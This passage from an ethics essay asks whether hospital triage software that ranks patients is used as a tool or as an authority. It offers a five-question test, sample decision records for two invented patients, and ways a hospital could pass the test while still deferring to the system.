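| Who answers to the claimant? | A named person who can explain the decision and change it | Nobody, or someone who can only repeat the output | Letters to patients, appeal procedures |
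| What happens if nobody acts? | The recommendation lapses | The recommendation takes effect | Default settings, deadlines |

An "authority" answer means only that people are treating the system as if it had a right to direct them. The hospital should then either change the arrangement or defend it openly.

The second question identifies penalties that people can face even when they have a legal right to override the system, such as the 1% target reported at UnitedHealth. The third needs a qualification, because requiring people to justify every departure from a recommendation would turn advice into something like an order. The hospital can ask for different reasons for different claims. A doctor who rejects a survival estimate should say what the system missed. A doctor who wants to move or operate on a patient who objects should justify doing so, even if she is following the recommendation.

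The fifth question can matter more than all the others. Suppose 50 patients a year object to a ranking and the staff have time to consider only 30 of the objections. If rankings take effect automatically after six hours, the hospital moves the other 20 patients without anyone having decided to. If rankings lapse, those 20 stay where they are. People waiting for those beds may die as a result, so lapsing isn't a neutral default, and the hospital has to answer to them for choosing it. But it prevents the system from moving patients just because the staff were too busy to consider their objections.

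Passing a system for three good answers out of five would be a mistake, because a hospital could give good answers to the first four questions and still run a system that moves patients automatically.

### A record for Ben

Ben's refusal would settle the matter whatever objective the system used, and he doesn't have to justify it to anyone. The surgeon records that he refused and that she didn't dispute the estimate, so the hospital can't mistake his refusal for a bad override. Her record, with invented details, might read as follows:

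| Entry | Surgeon's note |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Surgery: 18 expected life-years with it, 8 without. The system counts length of life only. |
| Patient's answer | Ben declines. He accepts both survival estimates and says that nobody may operate on him without his consent. |
| Capacity | We spoke on Monday and again on Wednesday. Both times he explained the operation, the alternative and the likely loss of ten years in his own words. |
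| Decision and reason | No surgery, because a competent patient has refused it. I have no quarrel with the estimates. |
| Effect on my figures | Exclude this case from any review of how often I override the system. |
| Who answers to Ben | I do. He can ring my office if he wants to talk or changes his mind. |
| If nobody acts | No operation. His other treatment continues, and I will see him in four weeks. |

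Ben would have the same right to refuse if he had instead disputed the 0.9 because his notes omitted a heart condition. In that case, the record would show an error in the data, and the hospital would learn something about its software.

### A record for Ana

Ana's case is harder because two other people are also owed an answer. Suppose the supplier's default setting adds up years across patients and the hospital's board has never discussed it. The answer to the first question then suggests that the system is being used as an authority, and a doctor who moved Ana because 14 is greater than 5 would be applying a rule set by someone who wasn't entitled to set it. But suppose the board has also adopted its own policy, similar to Dufner's compromise. A new patient needs at least a 0.4 chance of surviving to qualify for a bed, while a patient already in one keeps it unless her chance falls below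 0.3.

| Entry | Doctor's note |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Move Ana: 14 expected life-years for the two waiting patients, 5 for her. The total uses the supplier's setting, which the board has not approved. |
| Figures | I checked hers against this morning's scan. Her chance of surviving is still 0.5. |
| Ana's objection | She disputes none of the figures. She says nobody may take the bed from her while she still has a real chance. |
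| The other patients | Their doctors told me what they and their families want. Both need the bed. I rang four hospitals, and none has space before Thursday. |
| Decision and reason | Ana stays. Under the board's policy, we don't withdraw intensive care from a patient with a chance of 0.3 or more, even if others would gain more from the bed. |
| Who answers | I have told Ana and will speak to both families today. The ethics committee can meet within two hours if any of them contests the decision. |
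| If nobody acts | Ana stays. The ranking lapses at midnight, and I will review her chance of surviving tomorrow at eight. |

A hospital with a different policy could fill in the same form and move Ana. If its board had decided after public debate to save as many lives as possible, the doctor could cite that decision, tell Ana why she was losing her bed, and give her time to go to the committee. The system would count as a tool in both hospitals under the five questions. The questions show that people made the choice and whom Ana or the other families should challenge, but not which board chose the right policy or whether Ana's asserted right is valid.

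The record also lets the two families challenge the doctor's reasoning. They might say that 0.3 is too low, or that a policy protecting whoever arrived first is unfair to patients who fell ill a day later. They could not do this if she had written only that she had overridden the system.

### How a hospital could pass and still defer

The most obvious weakness is that a reviewer can satisfy the wording and still approve everything. She can have the power to disagree, face no penalty for it, and sign her name and write a reason each time, yet never consider deciding differently. Her approval rate alone can't show this, just as the Spanish police's 95% couldn't prove that they deferred blindly. A target for overrides would be worse, since staff could meet it by rejecting good recommendations at random.

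A hospital could learn more by mixing invented patients into a training session, some with recommendations that contain a plain mistake, such as another patient's survival estimate. If there are 20 such mistakes, a reviewer who notices only one in five has about a 1% chance of missing them all (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01), so a reviewer who does miss them all is almost certainly not checking. The test works only for mistakes that everyone would recognise, so it can't show whether she gave proper thought to Ana's right.

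Language models have made written reasons easier to fake. A busy doctor can approve the ranking, then paste into each record a different, well-argued paragraph that a model wrote in seconds. The reasons might be good, but they would have had no influence on the decision. Tasioulas feared the same of machines that justify themselves. The committee could ask the doctor to explain a few of her decisions aloud, without the record in front of her. She might still have worked out her reasons after deciding, as judges sometimes do, but she would at least have to understand them.

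The hospital also has an interest in giving answers that make it look good. Its managers could describe a supplier's default setting as their own choice because a committee once approved the purchase, or say that staff face no penalty when everyone on the ward knows they do. Someone from outside should check the contract and talk to the staff in private.

A system can also steer a decision without anyone deferring to its recommendation. Suppose the screen shows two options, moving Ana or leaving her, and leaves out that a hospital forty minutes away has two free beds. The doctor might think hard, overrule the ranking and write an honest record, and two people would still die because nobody had thought to ring that hospital. She can't account for an option she doesn't know is missing, so the form should include a space for what else she looked for before she chose.
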